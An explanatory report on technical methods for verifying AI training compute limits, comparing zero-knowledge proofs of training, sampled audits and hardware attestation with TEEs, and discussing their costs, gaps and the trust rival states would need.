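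Shavit proposed a sealed room containing computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside. The developer would bring in the transcript, and only the result of the check would leave. But the only chips that two rival states both trust might be of a kind the developer hadn't used for training. The run could then be replayed exactly only if the developer had chosen, before it began, to train with arithmetic that gives the same bits on both kinds of chip.

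## Could zero-knowledge proofs cover a frontier training run?

A zero-knowledge proof of a training run would let a regulator check the run without seeing the weights and without a sealed room. Estimates of the overhead differ greatly. Peigné and colleagues cite an overhead factor of about 5 × 10^5 from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, a cluster that takes 69 days to complete a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need more than 90,000 years to prove it. Peigné and colleagues argue that a developer could instead make such a run checkable for about 2% to 10% of its training budget. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months from June 2026.

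These figures measure different things. The overhead of 5 × 10^5 compares the work of proving a calculation with the work of doing it. Most of the 2% to 10% comes from making the run repeatable and recording it, so that the developer can later prove a few randomly chosen pieces and leave the rest unproven.

Measured overheads for training are lower than 5 × 10^5, but they come from easier tasks than pre-training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report an overhead of about 1,000 times for proving one LoRA step on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. LoRA leaves nearly all the weights frozen, whereas pre-training changes all of them.

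Part of the overhead arises because AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

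### From the first commitment to the last count

The protocol that Peigné and colleagues propose is for pre-training dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It works as follows.

1. The developer writes a specification of one training step. This lists every operation, the matrix sizes, the number formats, the order of additions, the random seeds and the way the chips exchange data. The developer then publishes one hash that commits it to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights, and keeps all three secret.
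2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one training step on them from the starting weights and proves in zero knowledge that it followed the specification. It can't prepare this proof in advance, because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will pick.
3. During training, the chips hash six arrays of numbers in each layer at every step: the layer's input and output, and the three inputs and the output of its attention calculation. The developer links these hashes in a chain, so it can't change one step without changing everything after it.
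4. A device outside the developer's control hashes the traffic between servers. Without this record, the developer could commit to a consistent history of a run that never took place.
5. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain and only then reveals a random seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check. The auditor committed to the seed before training, so neither side can adjust the selection to suit itself.
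6. For each selected step, the developer loads the saved weights, repeats the calculation on ordinary chips and passes the selected values to a zkVM. The zkVM proves that these values match the hashes and that each result follows from its inputs.

The zkVM never runs the training itself. It only checks results that the chips have already calculated, which takes far fewer equations.

For a compute limit, the developer also commits to a public maximum before training. Each step proof then updates a counter:

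F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t, where F(t) must not exceed the maximum

Suppose the developer of the 600-billion-parameter model trains it on 20 trillion tokens in a million steps. Each step takes 7.2 × 10^19 operations, so the counter reaches about 3 × 10^25 after step 412,000 and 7.2 × 10^25 at the end. If the maximum is 10^26, the developer could continue to step 1,388,888, but a proof for the next step would fail.

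The proof calculates the operations in each step from the secret specification, so the auditor doesn't see the matrix sizes. But Peigné and colleagues make the counter public, and publishing any compute total could reveal the model's approximate size. The developer could avoid this by keeping the counter in a commitment and proving only that it is below the maximum.

The counter also depends on a proof of every step, but the developer proves only the selected ones. This matters little if every step takes the same number of operations, since the total is then that number multiplied by the number of steps. The auditor still has to know how many steps there were, and the evidence for that comes from the network device.

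### Proving what the chips calculated

Earlier systems prove the computations of a whole-number version of a model. Peigné and colleagues consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show that the chips carried out a particular sequence of operations. Their protocol therefore works with the chips' own number formats, BF16 (16-bit) for the numbers being multiplied and FP32 (32-bit) for the running sums.

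A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and some significant digits, and a proof can treat each as a whole number. Suppose a chip keeps two significant digits and multiplies 1.2 × 10^3 by 3.4 × 10^2. It multiplies 12 by 34 to get 408, adds the exponents and rounds the result to 4.1 × 10^5. The developer supplies the rounded digits, 41, and the equations check that 10 × 41 differs from 408 by no more than 5. Peigné and colleagues estimate that, in binary, one multiplication and the addition that follows it take about 90 equations. A function of a single BF16 number needs only a lookup table, because it has 65,536 possible inputs.

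Chips round their results, so the proof has to recalculate individual entries of the matrix product, adding up the terms in the same order as the chip did. The shortcut of comparing weighted sums of rows and columns works only if every entry is exact.

In a typical matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, each entry is the sum of 16,384 products, so checking one entry takes about 1.5 million equations. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the matrix product has about 34 million entries, and checking them all would take 5 × 10^13 equations. The auditor therefore selects 4,605 entries at random to check.

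This number comes from the same sampling formula used for replayed training steps. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks all miss them is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance rises to 1%, and returning it to 10^-20 would take 46,052 checks.

Attention outputs get only 500 checks each, because recalculating one means going through the whole text. If 1% of them were wrong, 500 checks would miss the problem about once in 150 tries.

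These probabilities apply to a step that the auditor has selected. If 1% of all steps are false and the auditor selects 1,000 at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 1 in 23,000. If only one step in 100,000 is false, an auditor who selects 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing them all.

### The cost estimate

Peigné and colleagues estimate the costs for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million.

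| Item | Cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | 0.5–1.5% |
| Random challenges | About $326,000 | About 0.33% |
| Storing recent weights | About $50,000 a year | Under 0.1% |
| Proof of the first step | About $1,000 | Under 0.01% |
| Total | About $2–10 million | About 2–10% |

The $326,000 pays for 10,000 checks of single operations at about $12 each, 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass at $60 each, 100 checks of six layers in a row, and ten proofs of complete steps. Each complete proof takes about seven hours on 1,024 chips and costs about $14,000. Proving 1,000 complete steps would cost about $14 million, more than everything else in the table combined.

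A compute limit may need far fewer checks. Peigné and colleagues put the cost at $15,000 to $25,000, because a developer can understate its total in only a few ways. One is to train on more data than it committed to. If it used twice as much, half the data it trained on would be missing from the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding some of it. With 10% more data, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same chance. Extra training steps would show up as extra exchanges between servers.

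The developer could also train a larger model than it declared. Peigné and colleagues expect the auditor to notice this because the weights wouldn't fit the specification, but that assumes the developer committed to the larger model's weights. If it committed to a smaller decoy model and trained that as well, all the openings would be correct, and only the network record could reveal the larger model.

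### How firm the estimate is

Only some of the figures behind the estimate are measurements. Peigné and colleagues measured the slowdown from repeatable training on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight chips. It was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192, so longer texts would probably push it above the range in the table. The estimate of 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing assumes better software than the version they describe, which adds 1.6% to 3.3%. They also assume that one chip can prove a million equations a second, and acknowledge that this may be optimistic.

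The computation needed to prove a complete step is even more uncertain, because the estimate assumes that a step processes only 2,048 tokens. One chip running at 400 trillion operations a second could train on that many tokens in about 12 seconds. The proof would take about 7,200 chip-hours, or roughly two million times as long, even though it checks only a sample of the entries. This overhead is no lower than the factor of 5 × 10^5 that Peigné and colleagues set out to refute, so the saving in computation comes from proving only a small part of the run.

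Real training steps are much larger. Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost of their challenges for a run of 100,000 steps. Divided over that many steps, Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would come to 156 million per step. Each entry in the gradient of a weight matrix is the sum of contributions from all of those tokens, so recalculating one entry would take 156 million multiplications instead of 2,048. Under the same assumptions, a proof covering the whole step would cost about 2,000 times as much. The developer could instead commit to a separate gradient for each small batch and let the auditor choose among them, but it would have to hash more data and prove that it had added the gradients correctly.

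Storage is another difficulty. The estimate allows 81 terabytes for the weights from the latest 100 steps. But if the auditor reveals the seed only after training, the developer will already have deleted the weights for nearly every step the auditor might select. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The developer could instead recreate them from occasional checkpoints, or the two sides could divide the run into short periods and finish checking each one before the developer deletes its weights. Peigné and colleagues describe both options, but their security analysis applies only to a single check at the end.

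### Gaps in the protocol

The protocol covers only dense models, which excludes many leading ones. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, for example, are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a small part of the model. The model selects that part during training, so the specification can't fix it in advance. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres. Peigné and colleagues think all of these could be added without redesigning the protocol, but a compute limit that counts reinforcement learning couldn't rely on the current version.

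The network device can't record traffic between chips in the same server. This is a serious gap because developers often use tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix product among the chips in a server, typically eight. The chips exchange partial results over internal links, so this part of the calculation leaves no outside record.

Tensor parallelism also increases the slowdown from making training repeatable. In tests on large messages, the only settings that combined partial results in a fixed order cut the bandwidth between chips by 64% or 89%. Peigné and colleagues calculate that even the faster setting could make each step 6% to 10% longer, for a total overhead of 8% to 20%. They expect the real effect to be smaller because chips can exchange data while they calculate, and they propose special software to remove it. They have not tested either idea on a full training run.

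Hardware errors could make an honest developer fail a check. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without warning, perhaps once in 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 10 million chip-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such errors. A cheating developer could blame false results on hardware errors, and nobody yet has a reliable way to distinguish these errors from cheating.

Peigné and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems, and their timetable depends mainly on three. One is to make the backward pass of attention repeatable with a slowdown of less than 5%, compared with 23% to 82% now. Another is to match the traffic between servers to the arrays that the developer has hashed. This is difficult because the servers exchange partial sums, and the data layout changes with the settings of Nvidia's communication software.

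The riskiest part is proving backpropagation, the method that calculates gradients in the backward pass. If that were impractical, the protocol would need a new design. *zkDL* (2023) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training that includes backpropagation, for networks of up to 10 million parameters, although Peigné and colleagues write at one point that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million. VeriLoRA also proves backward passes, but only for LoRA.

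The full problem description explains the discrepancy. Nobody has proved backpropagation for a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic, with gradients that match the chip's results bit for bit. zkDL works with whole numbers and was designed for simpler networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. The unsolved part is therefore reproducing the chip's rounding throughout a full training step. Peigné and colleagues set a first target of a model with a million parameters, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

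### Proving one token in a billion

Random selection also came up in a 2026 online forum debate about how a data centre could show that it was only running inference on finished models and not secretly training new ones. One participant had proved single tokens from very small models, using the chip's exact floating-point arithmetic, and found that this took more than a million times as much computation as generating them. He argued that proofs would still be practical, because a data centre that used 0.1% of its computing on them could prove one token in 10^9. An operator that replaced genuine tokens with the results of other work could then expect to get away with about a billion of them before a random check caught one. That would amount to a few gigabytes of hidden communication, which he did not consider much of a threat.

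Another participant consulted specialists in zero-knowledge proofs and reported a problem with this calculation. A model's choice of token depends on all the tokens before it, so the proof has to cover them too. With 10,000 earlier tokens, each proof takes about 10,000 times as much work, and the same budget is enough to prove one token in 10^13. An operator could then expect to replace about ten trillion tokens, half as many as our developer used to train its model.

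Proving a complete reply at once spreads this overhead over all its tokens. But an operator could then fake complete replies and gain thousands of tokens each time the auditor missed a fake.

FlashProve makes the calculation much more favourable. Its highest measured overhead, 94×, already includes every token in the text, so a data centre could prove about one request in 94,000 with 0.1% of its computing. At 1,024 tokens per request, an operator could expect to fake about 96 million tokens before the auditor caught it. The chance of catching it would reach 99% after about 440 million faked tokens.

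Song points out that the figure of 94 compares proving a text with reading one, which a chip can do quickly because it processes many tokens together. The overhead would look smaller compared with writing a reply, which takes more chip time per token. But the figure is for a whole-number model and fairly short texts, and by default each proof certifies only one new token. Solberg tested Sable on texts four times as long, and attention takes more work per token as texts get longer. The figure also leaves out the prover's ordinary processors and memory, and the one-time commitment to the weights.

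Song's alternative, which checks random pieces of the floating-point calculation, never rejected an honest result in tests on 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations from five models. By default, though, a provider can get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Reducing that share to 10% increases the number of random checks from 315 to 2,073 and means the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work.

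Song needs many checks partly because it has no auditor. The provider generates its own challenges by the Fiat–Shamir method, so it can keep changing its data in private until the challenges happen to miss the false parts. The default settings account for 2^64 such attempts. In the protocol for training, the auditor reveals the seed after the record is final, so the developer gets only one attempt.

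For a compute rule, the main limitation of the overhead figure of 94 is that it applies only to inference. In a training run of a million steps, 0.1% of the computing would be enough to prove about ten steps at an overhead of 94, one step at the overhead of 1,000 that Xia and colleagues give for LoRA, and a five-hundredth of a step at 5 × 10^5. A data centre that serves customers handles billions of separate requests, so an auditor can check many of them by sampling a tiny fraction. A training run has far fewer steps, and each is enormous, so its auditor has to check small pieces of a step and rely on the hashes and the network record to show that those pieces belong to the run that took place.

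## What does remote attestation prove about an AI workload?

A verifier that trusts a chip's manufacturer can learn what the chip ran without needing a proof of the calculation. The hardware hashes a program as it loads, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that the machine's owner can't read. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) at close to its normal speed. For example, training on eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs is about 10% to 13% slower with this protection. But the report identifies only the program and the device, so its value to a regulator depends on what the program does.

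### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Suppose the developer and the regulator have agreed on a program, and the developer will run it on a server with Nvidia GPUs. The regulator wants to know that the server is running this program and not an altered copy.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the server that contains the GPU.
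2. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware (built-in software) that carries Nvidia's signature. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper.
3. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, creates a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system. It encrypts the TEE's memory and hashes the software as it loads. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
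4. The regulator sends a new random number, called a nonce. The main processor signs a report containing the nonce and the measurement, and the GPU signs one about its own identity, firmware and settings.
5. The regulator checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates, the nonce against the one it sent, and the measurement against a list of approved values.

Without the nonce, the operator could start the approved program once, save the report and keep sending copies of it while running something else.

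If the source code is public, the regulator can calculate the approved value itself by building the program and hashing it the same way.

A program can also add a hash of its input and output to the report, so that the signature covers its result. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Amazon's cloud servers. The researchers altered the program 10 times, the report 100 times and the output 100 times, and the checks detected every change. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5.

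### A program that counts operations

For a compute limit, the approved program could carry out the training and count the operations as it goes.

1. The program starts in a TEE and creates a pair of encryption keys. The signed report includes the public key.
2. The developer checks the report as well, since it is about to hand over its secrets. It encrypts the model's specification and the training data so that only this program can read them.
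3. The program trains the model. At each step it works out the number of operations from the sizes of the matrices and adds it to a private counter.
4. When training ends, the program compares the counter with 10^26. It gives the developer the encrypted weights and gives the regulator the words "below the limit" with a hash of those weights. The hardware signs this answer together with the measurement.

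The developer can read the program's source code to confirm that it sends the regulator nothing else. The matrix sizes are part of the encrypted input, so the regulator doesn't learn the architecture, which FlashProve and similar systems make public.

The program has to count in software because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, Nvidia disables the GPUs' performance counters in full confidential mode, since they could reveal what a workload is doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also considers the existing counters the weakest option against a determined cheater, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Tamper-resistant meters exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take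 another four years.

A simpler program could add up the operations recorded in a log that the developer supplies after training on ordinary machines. This would take almost no computation but, as with a zero-knowledge proof, the result would be only as accurate as the log. The training itself must run inside the TEE for the count to reflect operations that took place.

Long training runs also crash, and developers resume them from checkpoints. If the counter is stored only in the checkpoint, a developer could train from step 412,000 to step 500,000, then return to the checkpoint at step 412,000 and train differently from there. The counter would omit the first 88,000 steps, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations for the model with 600 billion parameters. The program could prevent this by posting a commitment to its counter in a public log at every checkpoint and resuming only from the latest checkpoint.

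### What a valid signature leaves open

An attestation signature remains valid even if the approved program contains a mistake. Suppose the program counts the forward pass but omits the backward pass, which accounts for two-thirds of the computation. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations would then be reported as 6.7 × 10^25 and pass the compliance check, even though the hardware and its report were genuine.

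The measurement also covers only what the hardware hashed when the TEE started. If the developer's secret input includes its own training code, that code could exploit a flaw in the approved program and change the counter. Jin and colleagues see a similar danger in their system, and suggest accepting only material that can't execute. For training, the developer would have to describe the model in a fixed format that the approved program can read. It couldn't use its own low-level code, which may be among the methods it most wants to protect.

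The program also can't determine where its data came from. Synthetic data reach it as ordinary text, so its count would leave out the operations our developer used to generate them. But the program can generate the starting weights itself, which prevents the developer from passing off a partly trained model as an untrained one.

A report from one server is not evidence about any other server. The developer could train a second model elsewhere, or train the finished weights further on an ordinary machine. The extra training would change the hash of the weights, but the regulator would notice only if it also checked which model the developer was using. All these checks assume that nobody has extracted a signing key from a chip.

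### From one GPU to a rack of 72

Nvidia's documents show that confidential computing supports workloads that run across several GPUs. Until recently, the lack of this support was the main objection to attesting large training runs, which need many GPUs. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the support did not yet exist, but he was citing earlier research and the claim was out of date.

Hopper, the Nvidia GPU generation that includes the H100, was the first to support confidential computing. In its standard confidential mode, a TEE can include one GPU. A second mode covers all eight GPUs in a server, but it leaves the traffic between them unencrypted and works only on certain air-cooled servers. Nvidia announced that attestation reports in this second mode cover both the GPUs and the switches connecting them.

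Blackwell, the next generation, can protect up to eight GPUs and encrypts the traffic between them. The white paper described this in August 2025, but customers had to wait for the software. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, one customer couldn't get the connections between eight GPUs to work, and someone replied that a later release would support them. A customer then confirmed that the newer driver worked.

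The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to protect a whole rack. Nvidia says it is now in full production. The company's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "near-unencrypted performance", but this claim is not an independent measurement.

A cluster of 16,000 GPUs would consist of 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each or 223 racks with up to 72 each, and every server or rack would have its own reports. The programs on these machines would have to check one another's reports before exchanging data and then combine their counts. Otherwise the developer could connect a server running a different program and leave its work out of the total.

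### Where the slowdown comes from

Early estimates for training on several GPUs were discouraging. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, imitated the encryption in software because Nvidia had not yet released the drivers. They studied training in which every GPU holds a copy of the model, so the GPUs must combine their gradients at each step.

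The GPUs do this by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, it takes 2(n − 1) rounds, and in each round every GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another, for a total of 4(n − 1) operations per GPU. The gradients of GPT-2 XL, the largest model tested, are split into 142 batches, so four GPUs each need 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations per training step. Training this model took 41.6 times as long as without encryption, and the average across all the models tested was 8.68 times. Larger batches reduced the figure for GPT-2 XL to about three times.

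Blackwell GPUs have dedicated encryption hardware, which greatly reduces the slowdown from confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), from the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, compared the same B200 server with and without protection. A training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without, a 13% slowdown. For a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, the slowdown was 11%.

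Protection did not slow the calculations inside the GPUs. The extra time went into encrypting the traffic between them, so the relative slowdown is larger when the calculations are faster. With 8-bit numbers, each step of the 41-billion-parameter model took 24% longer than without protection.

Inference slows down less, but only with the right software. The main processor must encrypt every command it sends to a GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In a test that imitated a language model writing text, with about 181 separate commands per step, the protected version took 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. Recording the whole sequence once and sending it as a single command reduced the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid found overheads of about 1% to 3% for well-configured inference, compared with 30% to 40% for standard software. Nvidia measured throughput losses of 1.0%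 to 7.5% on its newer B300.

These measurements cover only a single server, and the slowdown may be much larger when servers are connected. Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode on the B200 blocks this, so the data must pass through the main processor over an encrypted connection that carries about 10 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect on training across servers. A newer standard called TDISP would let network cards and GPUs exchange data inside the protected area, but all the hardware involved must support it.

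### Audits, guardrails and grants

Several research projects have used attestation to check other claims about AI. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed *Attestable Audits* for safety tests in which the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the auditor wants to keep its test questions secret so that the developer can't train on them. Both encrypt their files for a TEE, which runs the tests and publishes a signed record containing the score and hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

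When a customer later uses the model, a second TEE checks that the weights have the same hash and signs each reply. A regulator could use this step to link a "below the limit" report to the model a developer has deployed.

One prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Amazon's servers. It wrote 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on an unprotected GPU, and processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Much of this difference arose because Amazon's TEE required the model to run on CPUs, where the same work cost $2.61 to $3.01 even without the TEE. The compressed model also answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the GPU version. A GPU with its own TEE would avoid most of these drawbacks.

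Jin and colleagues wanted to let a developer prove that an AI agent uses a particular public guardrail while keeping the agent itself secret. A guardrail is a program that screens what the agent receives and does. Running in the TEE made replies and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, mainly because it needed more memory.

Their results also show that a valid report may establish little about safety. One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in their test. Because its code is public, a dishonest developer can also look for ways around it in private and still present genuine reports that the guardrail ran.

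Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies the same idea to public funding. An agency that assesses applications with an AI model's help may want to keep the model and its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model. A TEE would sign a record linking the application, the model, the rules and the score. Bicakci presents a design without measurements, but a compute rule could use two of its features.

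The agency publishes the approved hashes in advance, so it can't change the rules after seeing the results. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep this list, because an agency that controls it can approve its own changes. The record also contains a hash of the original application, so an applicant who kept a copy can hash it and check that the two match. No one outside a training run can check its synthetic data this way.

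### Proving where a chip is

Attestation can also help locate a chip, which matters for export controls and for agreements that limit a country's chips. Ansari describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to respond. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres.

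Overlapping circles from several servers narrow down the chip's location. An operator can make the chip seem farther from a server by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone closer to the server has the chip's key. A slow reply proves very little, because either the operator or a busy network could have caused the delay.

Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, costing less than $1 million over several years. He thinks the software version is achievable in the near term, while a version with strong tamper protection still needs research. Either version would show roughly where a chip was when it replied, but not what it was computing.

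### Cost and maturity next to zero-knowledge proofs

For inference, attestation takes far less computing time than a zero-knowledge proof. It adds a few percent, whereas FlashProve needed 72 to 94 times as much GPU time. The TEE also runs the model's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so a provider doesn't have to switch to a whole-number version.

The difference is less clear for training. A 13% slowdown would add about $13 million to the cost of a $100 million run, and about nine days to a 69-day run. Peigné and colleagues project that their sampling protocol would cost $2 million to $10 million, whereas the 13% was measured on hardware that companies can buy now. That measurement leaves out any slowdown from connecting servers.

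Attestation also covers every step, without requiring a repeatable run or stored weights for later checks. AFTUNE, by contrast, uses a TEE only to replay selected blocks. Attestation can handle mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning once someone writes an approved program that counts them correctly.

Commercial use of attestation is growing, though some of it is at an early stage. In September 2026, OPAQUE published a standard under which a customer's server receives the key to a model's weights only after attestation. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), OPAQUE says it tested this on real chips, but the public demonstration uses invented evidence and skips the check of the GPU's signature. Passing the demonstration therefore shows that the protocol's logic works, but not that a particular machine is secure.

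In his April taxonomy, Ansari judged that TEEs for AI chips still needed research before regulators could rely on them. One reason for that rating is weaker now that TEEs support many GPUs, but attacks on the hardware are another reason. In *Beyond Training*, a second taxonomy from September 2026, he examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen build on technology that companies already offer, but he rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that operates the models itself.

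## Whom must both sides trust when hardware vouches for the run?

Chip makers designed attestation mainly for customers who rent computers. A hospital that processes patient records on a cloud company's server, for example, wants to be sure that the company's staff can't read them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's main goals are to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering a customer's code and data. The cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers, because it would lose customers if anyone found out.

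A developer subject to a compute limit may own the machine that produces the evidence of its compliance. A developer that has exceeded the limit has a motive to forge a report, and it may have sole access to the hardware for months.

### What the signature rests on

A regulator that accepts a signed "below the limit" report must trust the makers of the main processor and the GPU, because a hidden flaw in either chip could let someone alter the count. The regulator must also trust that the signing keys are secure. Anyone who copied the key from one chip could sign reports in that chip's name, and anyone who controlled the manufacturer's own key could certify chips that don't exist. Nvidia could also sign an altered version of the GPU's firmware, perhaps because a government ordered it to.

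Attestation evidence consists of signatures made with keys that the hardware vendors installed, yet Nertney and Mandakolathur present attestation as a way to confirm that those vendors "did the right thing".

Finally, the regulator relies on whoever has physical custody of the machine. Nvidia promises protection against basic physical attacks but excludes sophisticated ones. In 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, researchers with physical access to servers defeated attestation and could obtain valid-looking reports, including for Nvidia GPUs. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix for the same reason.

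AMD sometimes fixes flaws that its guarantee doesn't cover. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released updates in December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that the guarantees themselves should cover physical access. They would have to for a compute limit, because the developer always has physical access to the hardware in its own data centre.

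### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

Besides relying on the vendor's word, a domestic regulator can use its legal powers to question the vendor's engineers, inspect the data centre and prosecute anyone who forges a report. The developer also has little reason to risk a fraud case to avoid the extra duties that come with exceeding a threshold. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also point out that a domestic regulator could use trusted intermediaries such as cloud companies. Rival states may have no intermediary that they all trust.

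Suppose the United States and China agreed on a limit. To accept reports from an American data centre, China would have to trust Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which are all subject to American law. If a Chinese data centre used the same chips, the United States would worry that the owner might tamper with them, and China would worry that they might leak its secrets. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya considers it unlikely that states will trust vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

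This suspicion has some history. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

Inspecting the chips may not show whether they can be trusted either. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers hid a malicious change in a chip without adding or moving any circuits, which made it nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nobody can patch this kind of flaw once the chip is in use. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey that found no single technique sufficient to verify a chip against a highly capable adversary.

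### Guarding the building

The simplest defence against physical tampering is to keep untrusted people away from the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the chip's report, because a machine in a tightly guarded data centre is harder for an attacker to reach.

This helps if our developer rents its GPUs from a cloud company, because the developer would then need the company's staff to help tamper with them. But if it trains in its own data centre, the endorsement comes from the party under suspicion, so the regulator would have to post its own guards or install cameras and seals. Rival states could agree to admit each other's inspectors, but guards can't detect a flaw that was in the chip when it arrived.

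### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Engineers could instead design the hardware from the start to resist owners who may want to cheat. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, whose design anyone can inspect. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes through. The guarantee processors could combine their compute counts over encrypted links and sign a claim that a model's total was below a limit, without revealing the total.

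The enclosure erases the secret keys if someone tries to open it, so the chip can no longer sign claims. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne explain that claims about past training need only an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, because inspectors can find them later. A guarantee about future training needs an enclosure that disables the chip, because an owner might otherwise break the seal openly and keep using the chip.

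Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready by 2027. They estimated that chip makers would need one to four years to build it into all leading designs, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the proposal appeared, the protected chips would not have replaced the older ones until between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding the processor to existing hardware, for example by replacing the network card, would be faster, but an owner could more easily separate it from the AI chip.

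Aarne and Petrie don't expect existing commercial designs to satisfy rival states, because vendors build them for lower-stakes uses and under pressure to release new chips quickly. An open design makes a backdoor harder to hide, but a suspicious state might still insist on designing the system jointly and hearing the reason for every design choice.

States that can't cooperate so closely could each supply a guarantee processor. Every output would have to pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Both states would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one enclosure inside another, each made by a different side. They consider it tolerable for the total overhead to rise from 5% to 10%.

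The states must also check that factories follow the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose taking one finished device in 1,000 at random for detailed testing and imaging. If a factory has altered 1,000 devices, the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. With 16,000 altered devices, enough for a training run the size of Llama's, it is almost certain. But a single altered device has a 99.9% chance of not being sampled, and one may be enough to steal a model. Random testing therefore protects a compute limit much better than it protects a developer's weights, provided that testers can recognise an altered chip.

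### What warhead inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. To confirm that a sealed container holds a genuine warhead, they could measure its radiation, but the measurements would also reveal secrets of its design. They can instead use an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements but shows only a green or red light. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that the inspector could use the device to extract secrets, and the owner could rig it to pass a fake.

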